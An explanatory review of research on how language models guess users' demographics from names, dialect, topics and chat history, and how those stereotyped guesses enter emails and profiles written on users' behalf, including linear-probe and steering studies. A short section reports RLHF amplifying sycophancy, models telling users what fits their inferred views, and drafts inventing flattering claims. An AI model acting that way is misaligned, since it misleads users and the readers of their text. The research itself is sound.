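# How language models' stereotyped guesses about a user shape the text they write for that user

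## What a user model is and what writing for someone involves

Large language models are the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Many people now ask them to write emails, job applications and personal profiles that go out under the user's name. The model usually has only a few facts about the person, fewer than the text needs, so it often fills the gap by guessing what sort of person is asking.

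*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) uses fictional users to test drafts such as a "short dating profile bio". One user, Alex Chen, has told the assistant about working as a software engineer at a startup in Seattle, going rock climbing last weekend and loving it, and having a cat named Pixel that knocked over a coffee that morning. A sentence in the bio saying that Alex enjoys climbing rests on those facts, so the paper calls it grounded. It calls a sentence fabricated if it says that Alex wants to meet someone with the same "passion for adventure", because nothing Alex told the assistant supports that.

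They also label a claim reasonable if it goes one common-sense step past the evidence. For example, a user who mentions watching anime until 4am may well be a night owl. They label a claim a stereotype if it is based only on the user's group or occupation, such as the claim that Alex's apartment has a modern, functional design because Alex is an engineer. They call stereotyped and fabricated claims together over-inference, and they found plenty of it in every model they tested.

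The labels record whether the evidence supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. Another of their fictional users is a female nurse who enjoys yoga. Suppose she mentions only her job, and the draft says she loves yoga. The sentence is true, but it is still a stereotype because nothing she said supports it, and the draft would have said the same about a nurse who dislikes yoga. The scheme is also rather strict, because it counts only the three facts as evidence, even though someone who asks for a dating profile presumably wants to meet someone. Sun and colleagues accept that this makes their counts an upper bound for requests of this kind.

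### Why predicting text rewards guessing who wrote it

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, written p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁). *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) formally defines a language model as this distribution. To produce a text, the software draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

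The model turns every token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the lists, mixing in information from earlier tokens, and the last layer's numbers give the probabilities for the next token. The numbers at each layer are called activations. They aren't labeled, but a word in the prompt can only affect a later word through them. If a model holds a guess about its user, the guess must be somewhere in the activations, and researchers can look for it there.

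Why would a guess be there at all? In the main phase of training, called pre-training, developers adjust the model so that it gives higher probability to the token that actually came next in an enormous collection of documents. Andreas shows what this rewards with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its articles come from authors who believe only the propositions in set A, a third from authors who believe only those in set B, and a third from authors who believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Nobody signs an article. The best prediction of the next sentence is then a weighted sum over the kinds of author:

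p(next | text) = Σ p(author | text) × p(next | author, text)

A made-up example shows how much the author term matters. Suppose the two sets are equally large, do not overlap, and authors pick from them at random. The first sentence is equally likely to come from A or B. If five sentences in a row come from A, no B-author could have written them, and an author who believes everything would produce such a run only one time in 32. The odds are therefore 32 to 1 that an A-author is writing, and the chance that the next sentence also comes from A is over 98%. A model that ignored authorship would still predict 50%. Models don't need to be instructed to identify authors, because doing so lowers their prediction error.

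Real training text also comes from many kinds of people, mostly without labels. Put groups in place of the encyclopedia's authors and the same sum produces stereotypes. If nurses mention yoga more often than other people do, the word "nurse" should raise the probability of "yoga", and as a bet on the average document that is correct. It is no evidence about the particular nurse who is asking. (Andreas adds that real models infer their authors much less cleanly than the toy case suggests.)

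Developers turn a pre-trained model into an assistant through further training, called post-training. *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of the AI company Anthropic, describes the result as a model that writes the lines of one character, the Assistant, in a dialogue with a user. The Assistant is easy to confuse with the inferred persona, which is the demographic or professional profile that the model guesses for the user. The two are closer in ghostwriting, because the Assistant's lines have to read as the user's own. When Alex asks for a dating profile, the model must guess the author of the text it is continuing, as it did in pre-training.

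### What human ratings add

Post-training commonly includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The further one answer's score is above another's, the more likely people are to prefer it. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers without letting it change too much from the original model.

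*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes an idealized version of this procedure, which multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results to sum to one. Here r is the answer's reward score, and β sets how strongly training favors high-scoring answers. When β is 1 and one answer scores a point higher than another, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.7. If raters prefer answers that agree with the user, and the reward model learns this preference, agreement becomes more common. Shapira and colleagues also count agreement with views that a question only implies through its framing or tone, so this kind of training can reward a model for picking up hints about the user and answering to suit.

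Ratings can't be the whole explanation, because *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that models already defer to a claim in the prompt before any post-training. Dropping an answer because the user objects comes mostly from post-training. Both papers are about opinions and facts, and neither shows that models go from agreeing with what a user thinks to writing what a user of that sort would write. That is plausible, though, since a rater who likes feeling understood may reward both.

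### User models, adaptation and stereotypes

A user model is information about the user that is held in a language model's internal activity and can affect its answers. It differs from the notes that some assistants save between conversations, which are ordinary text. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) contrasts older dialogue systems, which asked users about themselves or stored facts from the conversation in a separate memory, with current models, which infer a user's characteristics from hints in the prompt without being told to.

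Implicit personalization occurs when a model changes its answer to suit traits that it inferred but the user never stated. The term comes from *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024), which uses the example "What color is a football?" The spelling "color" suggests an American, so the answer is brown, while a British user who writes "colour" would expect black and white. Under the paper's formal definition, implicit personalization occurs if changing the asker's background, while keeping the question's meaning fixed, changes the probabilities of the possible answers.

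*Tailored to you* (2026) distinguishes adjusting to information that people gave about themselves from "second-order" personalizing, in which the model adjusts to its own inferences about them.

Some of this adjustment is useful. An eight-year-old needs a different explanation of gravity than a physics student does, so a model helps the child when it infers their age from the wording of the question. Jin and colleagues also class the football answer as welcome, but they class giving a worse answer to a student who seems to come from a poorer background as harmful. They consider telling a believer in misinformation what they want to hear a mixed case, because it pleases the user but harms others.

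Neplenbroek and colleagues use "stereotype" to mean an overgeneralization about an individual's characteristics based on the individual's group. In their example, a man says that he is a man, then talks about designing clothes, and the model infers from this hobby that he is a woman. They propose that a model should ideally keep to what users have said about themselves and otherwise stay fairly neutral, even when the conversation fits a stereotype.

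Taken literally, neutrality would rule out the football answer and perhaps the child's explanation of gravity. Sun and colleagues go further and say that eliminating over-inference would mean eliminating personalization, but their own scheme accepts one-step inferences as reasonable, which still allows plenty of personalization. I think the line should depend on what the model does with an inference as well as on the inference's size. If a model guesses that an engineer lives in a minimalist apartment and writes that down, it makes a claim about the engineer. It makes no such claim when it guesses that a reader is young and chooses shorter words, and the reader can ask for more detail if the guess was wrong. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) states the broader objection that implicit personalization reduces people to "feature vectors", or lists of measured traits.

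### Advice and ghostwriting

Suppose an assistant tells Alex that engineers tend to like plain, functional apartments. Alex can dismiss this, because Alex is the only reader and the one person who knows whether it applies.

A model might put the same guess in a user's dating profile as "I like my apartment plain and functional." The readers are strangers who can't check this, but they have good reason to believe it, because people generally know what their own apartments look like. The guess now reads as the user's own testimony, though there is no new evidence for it. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, observe that most studies of bias in language models look at how models depict people, and few look at whether models serve some users worse than others. Both questions apply to ghostwriting, because the model depicts the person it serves.

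Writing for a user belongs to a wider field called AI-mediated communication, which *The Assistant Erased You* (2026) defines as AI systems modifying, augmenting or generating messages on a person's behalf. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) note in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* that people routinely infer a writer's beliefs, personality and background from a text. They define distortion as a systematic difference between how readers see a writer through AI-assisted text and how they see the same writer through the writer's own text. A draft can therefore distort without containing a false sentence. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) points out that readers are less able to tell "who" they are dealing with if the user does not disclose the help.

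Users can catch some errors by reading the draft before sending it. Alex would surely strike out the mention of a dog. "Passion for adventure" is harder to catch, because it is vague, flattering and close enough to the truth, and because a dating profile seems to need some such line. The user also sees only one draft, and can't compare it with what another wording of the request would have produced. Van Koevering and Field print two requests for the same email about a mid-year review. One begins with "Compose an email" and the other with "Let's compose an email together", and the resulting drafts differ in the complexity of their language. Habits of phrasing are largely unconscious, so a user can't easily avoid them. A human ghostwriter also makes guesses, but can interview the client first. An assistant that goes straight to a finished draft gives the user no sign that there was anything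 to ask.

### Stereotype, invention and the default voice

An unfaithful draft can come from a stereotype or from plain invention. Stereotyped content depends on the person's group, so if Alex were a nurse who still climbed and had a cat, the draft would describe a different apartment. Plain invention doesn't depend on a group. Letters of recommendation are the clearest case in Sun and colleagues' account. Such letters are expected to describe achievements, but three casual remarks about work, climbing and a cat supply none, so the draft says that Alex "demonstrated exceptional leadership". A nurse or a bricklayer might get the same line, because it comes from the form of the letter.

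The remaining cause is a default voice that the model gives everybody, which affects manner more than facts. *PersonaMail* (2026) describes a polite, generic email that has lost the writer's casualness, humor and cultural references. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) uses the phrase "algorithmic mono voice". Post-training may contribute to this. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) reports that models trained with human feedback put nearly all of their probability on a single next token, more so than models that have only been pre-trained, which leaves less room for an individual's unusual word choices. A default voice involves no guess about the user, but it can still make the user sound like a particular kind of person because every way of writing has social associations.

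Fixing one cause can also make another worse. In the analysis in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026), writers who share one assistant drift toward one norm, while personalized assistants lead to a different outcome for each author. This supports personalization if the assistant learns from the author's own writing. If it relies on a guess about the author's group, it gives each group one voice, which may be worse than one voice for everyone.

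A single sentence isn't enough to tell whether an invented detail came from a stereotype or from the model's default voice. Sun and colleagues label "passion for adventure" as fabricated, reasonably given the evidence. The phrase is a stereotype about climbers if it appears in their profiles but not in those of chess players, and part of the default voice if it appears in everyone's. Telling these apart requires comparing drafts for many users, with the stated facts held fixed and the hints about group varied.

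## The cues from which a model guesses who is writing

Alex Chen's request for a dating profile hints at more than the three facts it states. The surname suggests a family background, the job suggests a man, based on averages, and the climbing suggests someone fairly young. Each of these details is a cue, which is anything in the prompt that hints at who the user is.

### Stated identity, names and dialect

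The plainest cue is a statement such as "I'm a Black man." Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared such statements with three indirect cues in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They took requests for advice about health, pay and the law, including one in which a user reports "unexplained weight loss for two days" and asks whether to see a doctor. They added a cue to each request and asked the model whether the user was Black, White or of unknown race. The table shows how often two models answered "Black" when the cue indicated a Black user.

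| Cue | Example | Llama-3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated identity | A memory note: "User is a Black male" | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Name | A memory note: "User name is Tyrone" | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Dialect | "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days" | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| Earlier chat | A question about converting a Cadillac Escalade to electric | under 2% | under 2% |

The figures for names are ranges because the researchers used three lists of names. Without any cue, Llama answered "White" nearly every time, while GPT-5.2 answered "Unknown". GPT-5.2's figures may therefore be low because it defaults to "Unknown", which is a sensible answer when the only evidence is a first name.

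For the dialect cue, GPT-5 nano translated the requests into African American Vernacular English, and a native speaker checked the translations. Many Black Americans don't speak this dialect, and some of its speakers aren't Black. A third model, OLMo-2, never answered "Black" for these prompts, but dialect shifted its advice more than it shifted the other two models' advice. So the wording of a request can change a model's answer even if its output includes no guess about the user's group.

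People rarely tell a model their gender or age, which would be the strongest cue. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. About a third of the 1.24 million messages contained personal information. Of these, only 0.3% revealed the user's gender and 1.5% their age, while a quarter were about jobs or education.

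### Topics, phrasing and emoji

A model may treat a question such as "Why does my Linux server keep dropping connections?" as evidence of the user's gender, even though the user hasn't mentioned it. Zaman and Garimella removed the messages in which users stated their demographics, which left 1,057 people. They had Llama-3.3-70B guess each person's gender, age bracket and country from the remaining messages and explain its answers. In a sample of 600 explanations, they found that the model repeatedly associated technical topics with men, technical skill with Westerners, fluent English with Americans and contemporary interests with young people.

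A model's explanation isn't necessarily what produced its answer, but the errors are consistent with the explanation. Of the 124 users the model placed outside the four countries, it placed 113 in the United States or the United Kingdom.

Phrasing is a separate cue, because two people can ask for the same thing in different ways. The requests "hiii can u write my landlord about the heating 😭" and "Please draft a letter to my landlord regarding the heating" should lead to much the same letter. Zaman and Garimella found that the model associated brief, informal language with people aged 25 to 34. They didn't test emoji separately, so it isn't clear how much the crying face adds to that association. Hedges and tag questions are also phrasing cues.

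In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) tested phrasing as a cue by asking six models to match three exam answers about happiness to labels giving each writer's age and gender. The students, aged 17, 28 and 45, had written their answers by hand. The 45-year-old wrote about hockey tickets. The 17-year-old wrote the most formal of the three answers and ended it by saying that he was content with life but unsure whether he was happy.

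DeepSeek V4 attributed the teenager's answer to an adult in 90% of trials, and Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o did so in 81%. The rate was 50% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 29% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 8% for Claude Fable 5. Matching texts to labels is easier than guessing an age outright, because a model can rule out the other two labels. When Lee asked for an age without offering labels, Claude Fable 5 got the teenager's age roughly right 26% of the time, and Gemini, the best of the six models, did so 33% of the time. Lee used only three texts and chose them because they defy expectations, so the figures show how badly phrasing can mislead a model but don't measure how often it does.

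### Occupation and expertise

Users often state their occupation, and when they don't, the task may reveal it. "Turn these ward notes into a handover for the night shift" probably comes from a nurse. There is much less evidence on how well models guess occupation than on how well they guess gender.

*Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) reports a test in which models read 50 tweets per user and chose among 18 groups of occupations. GPT-4o was right for 68% of users, DeepSeek for 71% and Gemini for 78%. With 38 narrower groups, the three scored between 56% and 62%. BART, a much older and smaller model, reached 70% on the 18 groups after seeing a few examples. The correct answers came from annotators who had read the users' profiles and tweets, so the scores measure agreement with a human reader rather than with the users. Tweets also differ from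 requests to an assistant.

A user's expertise is even harder to guess. In *Clarify User Expertise*, Cao and Huang (2026) gave GPT-4o questions from two standard test sets as if users had asked them. The model had to place each user at one of five levels, from novice to expert, or answer "unknown". Asked directly, it answered "unknown" for 28% of the questions in one set and 83% in the other. Its answers also changed from run to run. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect, agreement across five runs was 41 on one set and 31 on the other.

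Cao and Huang measured only consistency, because there is little data that pairs a question with its asker's real level. They also point out that anyone can paste in a question full of jargon. *ExPerT* (2026) describes a system that gives GPT-4.1 more information, including earlier examples from the same user and typing behavior such as hesitations and corrections.

### Memory of earlier chats

Some assistants can draw on earlier conversations, which can add many more of the same cues. A user might type only "Write a short bio for my team's page", but the assistant may also have last month's questions about visas and daycare.

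The single earlier chats that Tonneau and colleagues used revealed almost nothing about race to the models. Long histories reveal more. Llama-3.3-70B guessed gender correctly for 73% of Zaman and Garimella's users and country for 59% from the first 5% of each person's messages. With the whole history, it guessed gender correctly for 76% and country for 81%. Some traits are harder to guess than others, even for a stronger model. In *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026), GPT-5.2's inferences about family composition were among its weaker ones.

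### How accurate the guesses are

In 2024, GPT-3.5 guessed the gender of people on the dating site OKCupid correctly 86% of the time, from about 300 words of their profiles. It was right about 80% of the time on student essays about set topics. On age and sexual orientation, it did no better than guesses based only on how common each answer was. These results are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and people set out to describe themselves in a dating profile, which they don't do when they ask for help with a spreadsheet.

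In a newer study, Zaman and Garimella used real requests. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of a group's members that the model finds with the share of its guesses for that group that are right. A perfect score is 1. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Country was easy to guess partly because many Brazilians write in Portuguese. The gender result is less impressive than it looks, since 66% of the users were men and a model that always answered "male" would have been right that often. Among 212 Indian users who answered extra questions, the model scored 0.78 for education and 0.56 for income.

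*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) found that models do much worse with a single conversation. The study used two collections of real conversations whose participants had reported their own demographics. PRISM has 8,011 conversations with people from 75 countries. The Community Alignment Dataset supplied 26,521 English conversations with people in India and the United States.

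Kimi K2.6 was shown one PRISM conversation at a time and asked to choose an answer for each of seven attributes. The table compares its F1 scores, out of 100, with those of a majority baseline, which always gives the most common answer. The scores are calculated so that they roughly equal the percentage of correct guesses.

| Attribute | Kimi K2.6 | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
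| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |

Kimi beat the baseline only on English proficiency and gender. It overused common answers such as "male" and "18 to 34", and never guessed that anyone was 55 or older. The researchers had switched off its reasoning mode and asked for all seven attributes at once, so it might do better with a more careful setup.

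A model's activations could also encode a guess that its output doesn't state. To check for this, researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict an attribute from a model's activations, on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The best probes reached an F1 of about 0.4 when distinguishing all the groups, and about 0.7 when distinguishing two groups of equal size, where random guessing would score about 0.5. The activations contain some information about the user's group, but not much.

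These results conflict less with Zaman and Garimella's than they seem to, because the studies used very different amounts of text. Zaman and Garimella's users had sent an average of roughly a thousand messages each, so even 5% of a history is around fifty messages, while a PRISM conversation is usually a few turns long. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026, and Lee's study, which comes closest, has only three texts.

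### Topic as the carrier of the signal

The topic of conversation may explain why different groups get different advice even if models can barely tell who is asking. Neplenbroek and colleagues added questions about salary, benefits, health, law and politics to the end of each conversation, then tried to predict the model's answers from the user's demographics and from features of the conversation, such as its topic, emotions and readability. Topic was generally the best predictor. For example, Llama recommended asking for a higher salary after a conversation about luxury travel than after one about budgeting or job hunting.

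Groups differ in what they talk about. In PRISM, younger, non-white and unmarried people talked about job searches more often. This helps explain why younger users got slightly lower salary recommendations, even if the model didn't guess anyone's age. The differences between groups were small. The largest statistically significant gap in recommended salary was $883, while recommendations from two individual conversations could differ by up to $20,000.

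Including topic in the analysis reduced the influence of demographics by only about 15%. The Community Alignment Dataset is also of limited use for studying topics as cues. The researchers supplied the opening prompt for three quarters of its conversations, so the topic reveals little about the person. Still, the result complicates the study of drafts. If a model writes a humbler application letter for someone who has been asking about budgets, the letter may look like a stereotype of young people even though the model never inferred an age.

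### Why guesses look better on synthetic text

Earlier studies reported that models were good at inferring demographics from synthetic conversations. The models probably did well because the conversations contained stereotypes they had also learned. Suppose a researcher asks a model to write messages from a 70-year-old woman. The model will probably mention grandchildren and gardening, because it associates these with older women. Another model with similar training makes the same association and guesses correctly. The two models share a stereotype, so the correct guess isn't evidence that either could recognize a real 70-year-old woman. Conversations built around stereotypical foods and hobbies have the same problem.

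Real users have no reason to sound typical of their demographic group. One person in PRISM asks how to earn extra money to pay off credit card debt, and another asks how to open a portal to another dimension. Neither question reveals much about age or gender.

Even among real texts, some kinds reveal more about the author than others. In *SocioProbe*, Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to predict the author's gender from the activations of RoBERTa, an older language model. The classifiers scored about 81 out of 100 on Facebook posts by public figures but only 57 on posts by members of the US Congress, who write more formally. Job applications are formal too, so they may reveal less about their authors than casual posts do.

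### Right about the group, wrong about the person

A cue can be useful on average and still fail for everyone who doesn't fit the pattern. In a hypothetical group of 660 men and 340 women, if 40% of the men and 20% of the women ask about Linux, that is 264 men and 68 women. A model that guesses everyone who asks about Linux is a man will be right for about 80% of these 332 people, but wrong for all 68 women.

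The real errors that Zaman and Garimella report are lopsided in the same way. Llama mistook 165 of the 360 women for men, but only 56 of the 697 men for women. It put none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. If a model made such errors when ghostwriting a draft, they would affect the people whom a stereotype describes worst.

Lee's teenager was writing for a teacher, which is enough reason to write formally at any age. When Lee added a reminder that writers adapt to their audience, two models improved but the three weakest did not. Those three models' average stated confidence had ranged from 73% to 88%, though they matched the answers no better than chance.

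More text doesn't necessarily help. Llama guessed women's gender correctly 46% of the time from a quarter of each woman's history and 50% of the time from all of it. A woman who works in software will probably keep writing about software, and the model takes each of those messages as further evidence that she is a man.

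## Reading the guess inside the model with linear probes

A model can make a guess about the user that doesn't appear in its written answers. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked the chatbot Llama-2-Chat-13B to name the user's gender at the end of a conversation, and it declined 88% of the time. In one of their examples, though, the middle layers favored the correct gender before the last two layers overrode it. A linear probe can detect such a guess because it uses the model's activations rather than the text it writes.

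### How a linear probe works

To train a probe for age, researchers need conversations with users whose ages they know. They run each conversation through the language model and save the activations at one token in one layer. In Llama-2-Chat-13B, this gives a list of 5,120 numbers, h. Because the choice of token matters, Chen and colleagues added "I think the age of this user is" to the end of each conversation and saved the activations at the final "is", where the model is about to name an age.

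The probe has 5,120 weights, w_k, and one constant, b_k, for each possible answer k, such as "child" or "adult". It multiplies each activation by the matching weight, adds up the products and adds the constant, which gives a score for that answer. A formula known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

p(k | h) = exp(w_k · h + b_k) / Σⱼ exp(w_j · h + b_j)

Scores of 2 for "child", 1 for "adult" and 0 for "older adult" would become 67%, 24% and 9%.

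Training adjusts the probe's weights and constants to raise the probability of the right answer, without changing the language model. With thousands of weights and sometimes only a few hundred examples, a probe can memorize its training data, so researchers usually penalize large weights and measure accuracy on examples kept out of training. They repeat the training and testing for each layer, since information that is clear in a later layer may be barely present in one near the input.

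Chen and colleagues trained a separate yes-or-no probe for each group (child or not, adult or not), using the two-answer version of the same formula. The probe in *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) first rescales every activation to a common average and spread. Expressing its weights in the model's own units requires undoing that rescaling.

Those units matter because the weights also define a direction. Moving the activations along w_k raises the score for answer k, so researchers can add a multiple of w_k while the model is writing and see whether the text changes. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) describes probes as surprisingly effective for both measuring and steering, given that the networks are nonlinear.

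Researchers keep the probe simple because a larger classifier might work out the user's age itself from scattered hints in the activations, and its success would then be weak evidence that the model had guessed the age. A simple probe can only choose from a fixed list of answers, unlike decoders that answer open questions about the user. It can also detect information that has no effect on the output. For example, Van Koevering and Field could weakly detect the gender of a sign-off name that made no difference to the drafts.

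Low scores are ambiguous as well, since the model may hold no guess or the test may have been too weak to find one. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) argues that a probe's performance depends on the number of examples, how many of them carry any demographic evidence, and how the model arranges the information.

### The probes on Llama-2-Chat

Chen and colleagues wanted to read the model's guesses about a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status (class, for short). They found no suitable collection of real conversations with labeled users, so they used GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat to generate 13,900 conversations. A typical prompt gave the user's gender and included the line "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender."

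As a check, GPT-4 then guessed each invented user's attributes. Its guesses matched the intended labels in 88% of the age conversations, 93% of the gender ones and 95% of the class ones. It couldn't judge education reliably unless the user stated their level of education. Chen and colleagues had also planned to include non-binary users, but dropped them because the generated conversations and the resulting classifiers confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

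The researchers trained two kinds of probe. A reading probe uses the activations at the end of an unfinished sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is". A control probe uses the activations at the end of the user's last message, just before the model answers. On the held-out fifth of the conversations, the best reading probes were right 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the attribute, and the control probes 91% to 96%. Having the model complete the sentence in words was much less accurate, at 86% for gender, 77% for class, 60% for age and 45% for education.

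Accuracy also rose from layer to layer. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that the probes weren't simply picking up the raw text, but it is weak evidence, because a model that only passed along which words had occurred would produce the same rise. A reading probe always uses the activations at the same word, "is", and these start out identical in every conversation. Any information about the user has to reach that word from earlier tokens as the layers process the text.

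Chen and colleagues' test on human writing is more convincing. They gave the model five comments from each of 3,044 Reddit users of known gender. The reading probe, trained only on invented conversations, averaged 85% accuracy across men and women, while the control probe averaged 70%. So the reading probe had learned more than the habits GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat show when inventing dialogue. It could still have learned ordinary gendered vocabulary, which people also use on Reddit.

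To find out whether the directions affected the model's answers, they steered it. At layers 20 to 29 they replaced the activations h with

h + N · v

where v is the probe's direction scaled to length one and N, the strength, was 8. For each attribute they asked 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated two answers to each question, steered toward contrasting groups, and GPT-4 had to work out which answer was meant for which group.

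| Attribute | Steering success, control probes | Steering success, reading probes |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 100% | 90% |
| Gender | 93% | 80% |
| Education | 100% | 87% |
| Class | 97% | 93% |

The control probes were slightly worse at reading attributes but better at changing the model's answers. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the control probes were trained on activations the model uses for many different requests, while the reading probes were trained on activations from one artificial task.

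Some of the changes introduced factual errors. When a user in Los Angeles asked how to get to Hawaii, the model suggested both direct and connecting flights. When steered toward a low-class user, it wrote that there were no direct flights, which is false. When steered toward a user with little schooling, it used emoji and a comparison to the game of telephone to explain how cells use DNA, and wrote incorrectly that a cell's new copy of itself "is called a protein". The version for college graduates explained the biology correctly.

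These effects are strong, and Chen and colleagues went on to build a dashboard that lets users see and change the readings. But in the experiment they added the direction from outside, at a strength they chose because it worked on a few trial questions. The experiment shows that Llama-2-Chat responds to such a change. It doesn't show how large the same signal is in an ordinary conversation.

### What the words alone give away

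Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, repeated the reading task without a language model. The classifier counts the words, word pairs and short runs of characters in each conversation, and gives less weight to those that are common across conversations. It was trained on the same labels as the probes, with no other information about men, teenagers or rich people, and performed almost exactly as well as the probes.

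Garg uses four terms to interpret this. The floor is the score that a simple description of the input already makes possible, which here means the word counts. The ceiling is the best score that the complete input allows. The headroom is the difference between them, and the normalized score U is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A U of 0 means the probe does no better than the simple description, and a U of 1 means it recovers everything the input allows. Another of Garg's examples leaves the probe plenty of room to improve on the simple description. The spelling of place names around the world explains 0.61 of the variation in their coordinates, while a probe on Llama-2-70B explains 0.91. With the ceiling set to 1, U is 0.30 / 0.39, or 0.77. The model evidently encodes a good deal of geography that can't be inferred from the spelling.

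For Chen and colleagues' probes the picture is very different. The table gives accuracies as fractions, with the 95% confidence interval for each floor.

| Attribute | Floor | Reading probe | Control probe | U, reading probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Gender | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| Education | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 | −0.24 |
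| Class | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.14 |

Every reading probe's accuracy falls within the floor's interval, and every control probe's accuracy falls below the floor. The values of U exaggerate the real differences. For age, the headroom is only about two percentage points, or about 16 of 800 test conversations, so a few correct guesses by chance would change U a lot. Garg therefore relies on comparing the accuracies directly. The ceiling is assumed to be 1 because it can't be estimated for this data, but this hardly matters when the probe and the floor have about the same accuracy.

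The words that reveal the four attributes come from the invented users. With the chatbot's turns removed, word counts still predicted the attributes with 91% to 98% accuracy. Garg also trained the word counter on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's. Accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, and Garg concludes that part of the cue is the style of the model that wrote the conversations. This explanation fits age and class better than gender, because a word counter trained and tested only on Llama-2-Chat's conversations was just 77% accurate for gender, compared with 76% for the one trained on GPT-3.5's. Llama-2-Chat's conversations may contain fewer clues about gender.

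Llama-2-Chat may still have a user model, and Garg doesn't claim otherwise. When the answer is nearly explicit in the text, a model that represents its user very accurately and a program that counts words will both score near 100%. Garg's method also doesn't undermine the steering results, because it measures how strongly a probe's accuracy counts as evidence and doesn't test whether the model uses the information.

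Garg writes that a proper test would need data in which the wording doesn't cue the attribute. Taken literally, this is impossible, because a language model has only the wording to go on. But a test can use training examples whose words don't help with the test examples. In Garg's reanalysis of probes for truth, for example, a word counter was trained on true and false comparisons of numbers, then tested on whether Spanish words had been translated correctly. It was right 49% of the time, which is chance. Probes with the same training were right 97% of the time, so they must have used information from the model that the training sentences don't contain.

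### Training on introductions, testing on stereotypes

*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2025), which came out before Garg's analysis, separates training and test text in a similar way. It also avoids invented conversations like those of Chen and colleagues, which convey the user's group mostly through stereotypes.

Neplenbroek and colleagues built 14,000 conversations from templates instead. The user opens each one with an introduction, then in each of six rounds mentions a food, drink, hobby or character trait (for example, "I often eat miso soup, it's my favorite food") and asks for advice. The 404 stereotyped items came mostly from 141 social science articles, and the neutral items included bread, water and watching movies. The study covers thirteen groups, but the researchers found no stereotyped items for non-binary people.

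| Introduction | Topics | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No identity ("Hello, I want to ask you some questions") | Neutral | 250 |
| No identity | Stereotypes of one group | 3,000 |
| Stated identity ("Hi, I'm a 16-year-old") | Neutral | 3,250 |
| Stated identity | Stereotypes of a different group | 7,500 |

Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B served as the assistant. All three are small models from 2024. Probing requires access to a model's activations, so outside researchers mostly use models they can download and run. These results may not carry over to the much stronger assistants of late 2026.

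The probes were trained only on introductions, between 442 and 1,282 per attribute, with one class for each group and another for "no information". In every model they reached 100% accuracy on held-out introductions. This is unremarkable because the introduction states the answer, and a word counter would find it too. The same probes' predictions several rounds later, when the user has been talking about food, are more interesting.

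Neplenbroek and colleagues compared the probes with three other measures. The first was surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a word, which needs no trained probe. They measured the surprisal of each group's name after "I think the race of this user is" and counted how often the right group had the lowest value. The other two measures used the model's answers to direct questions, such as "What is my race?", and to indirect requests, such as "Write a story about me attending a cultural festival from my culture." An answer counted only if it named the group in question and no other. This rule misses some guesses, because a story about Lunar New Year that never used the word "Asian" didn't count.

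The first test measured whether the models kept track of an identity the user stated. The table gives the percentage of correct results after six rounds of neutral topics.

| Model and attribute | Probe | Lowest surprisal | Direct question | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, age | 87 | 89 | 55 | 38 |
| Gemma, gender | 94 | 69 | 15 | 55 |
| Gemma, race | 100 | 92 | 41 | 58 |
| Gemma, class | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
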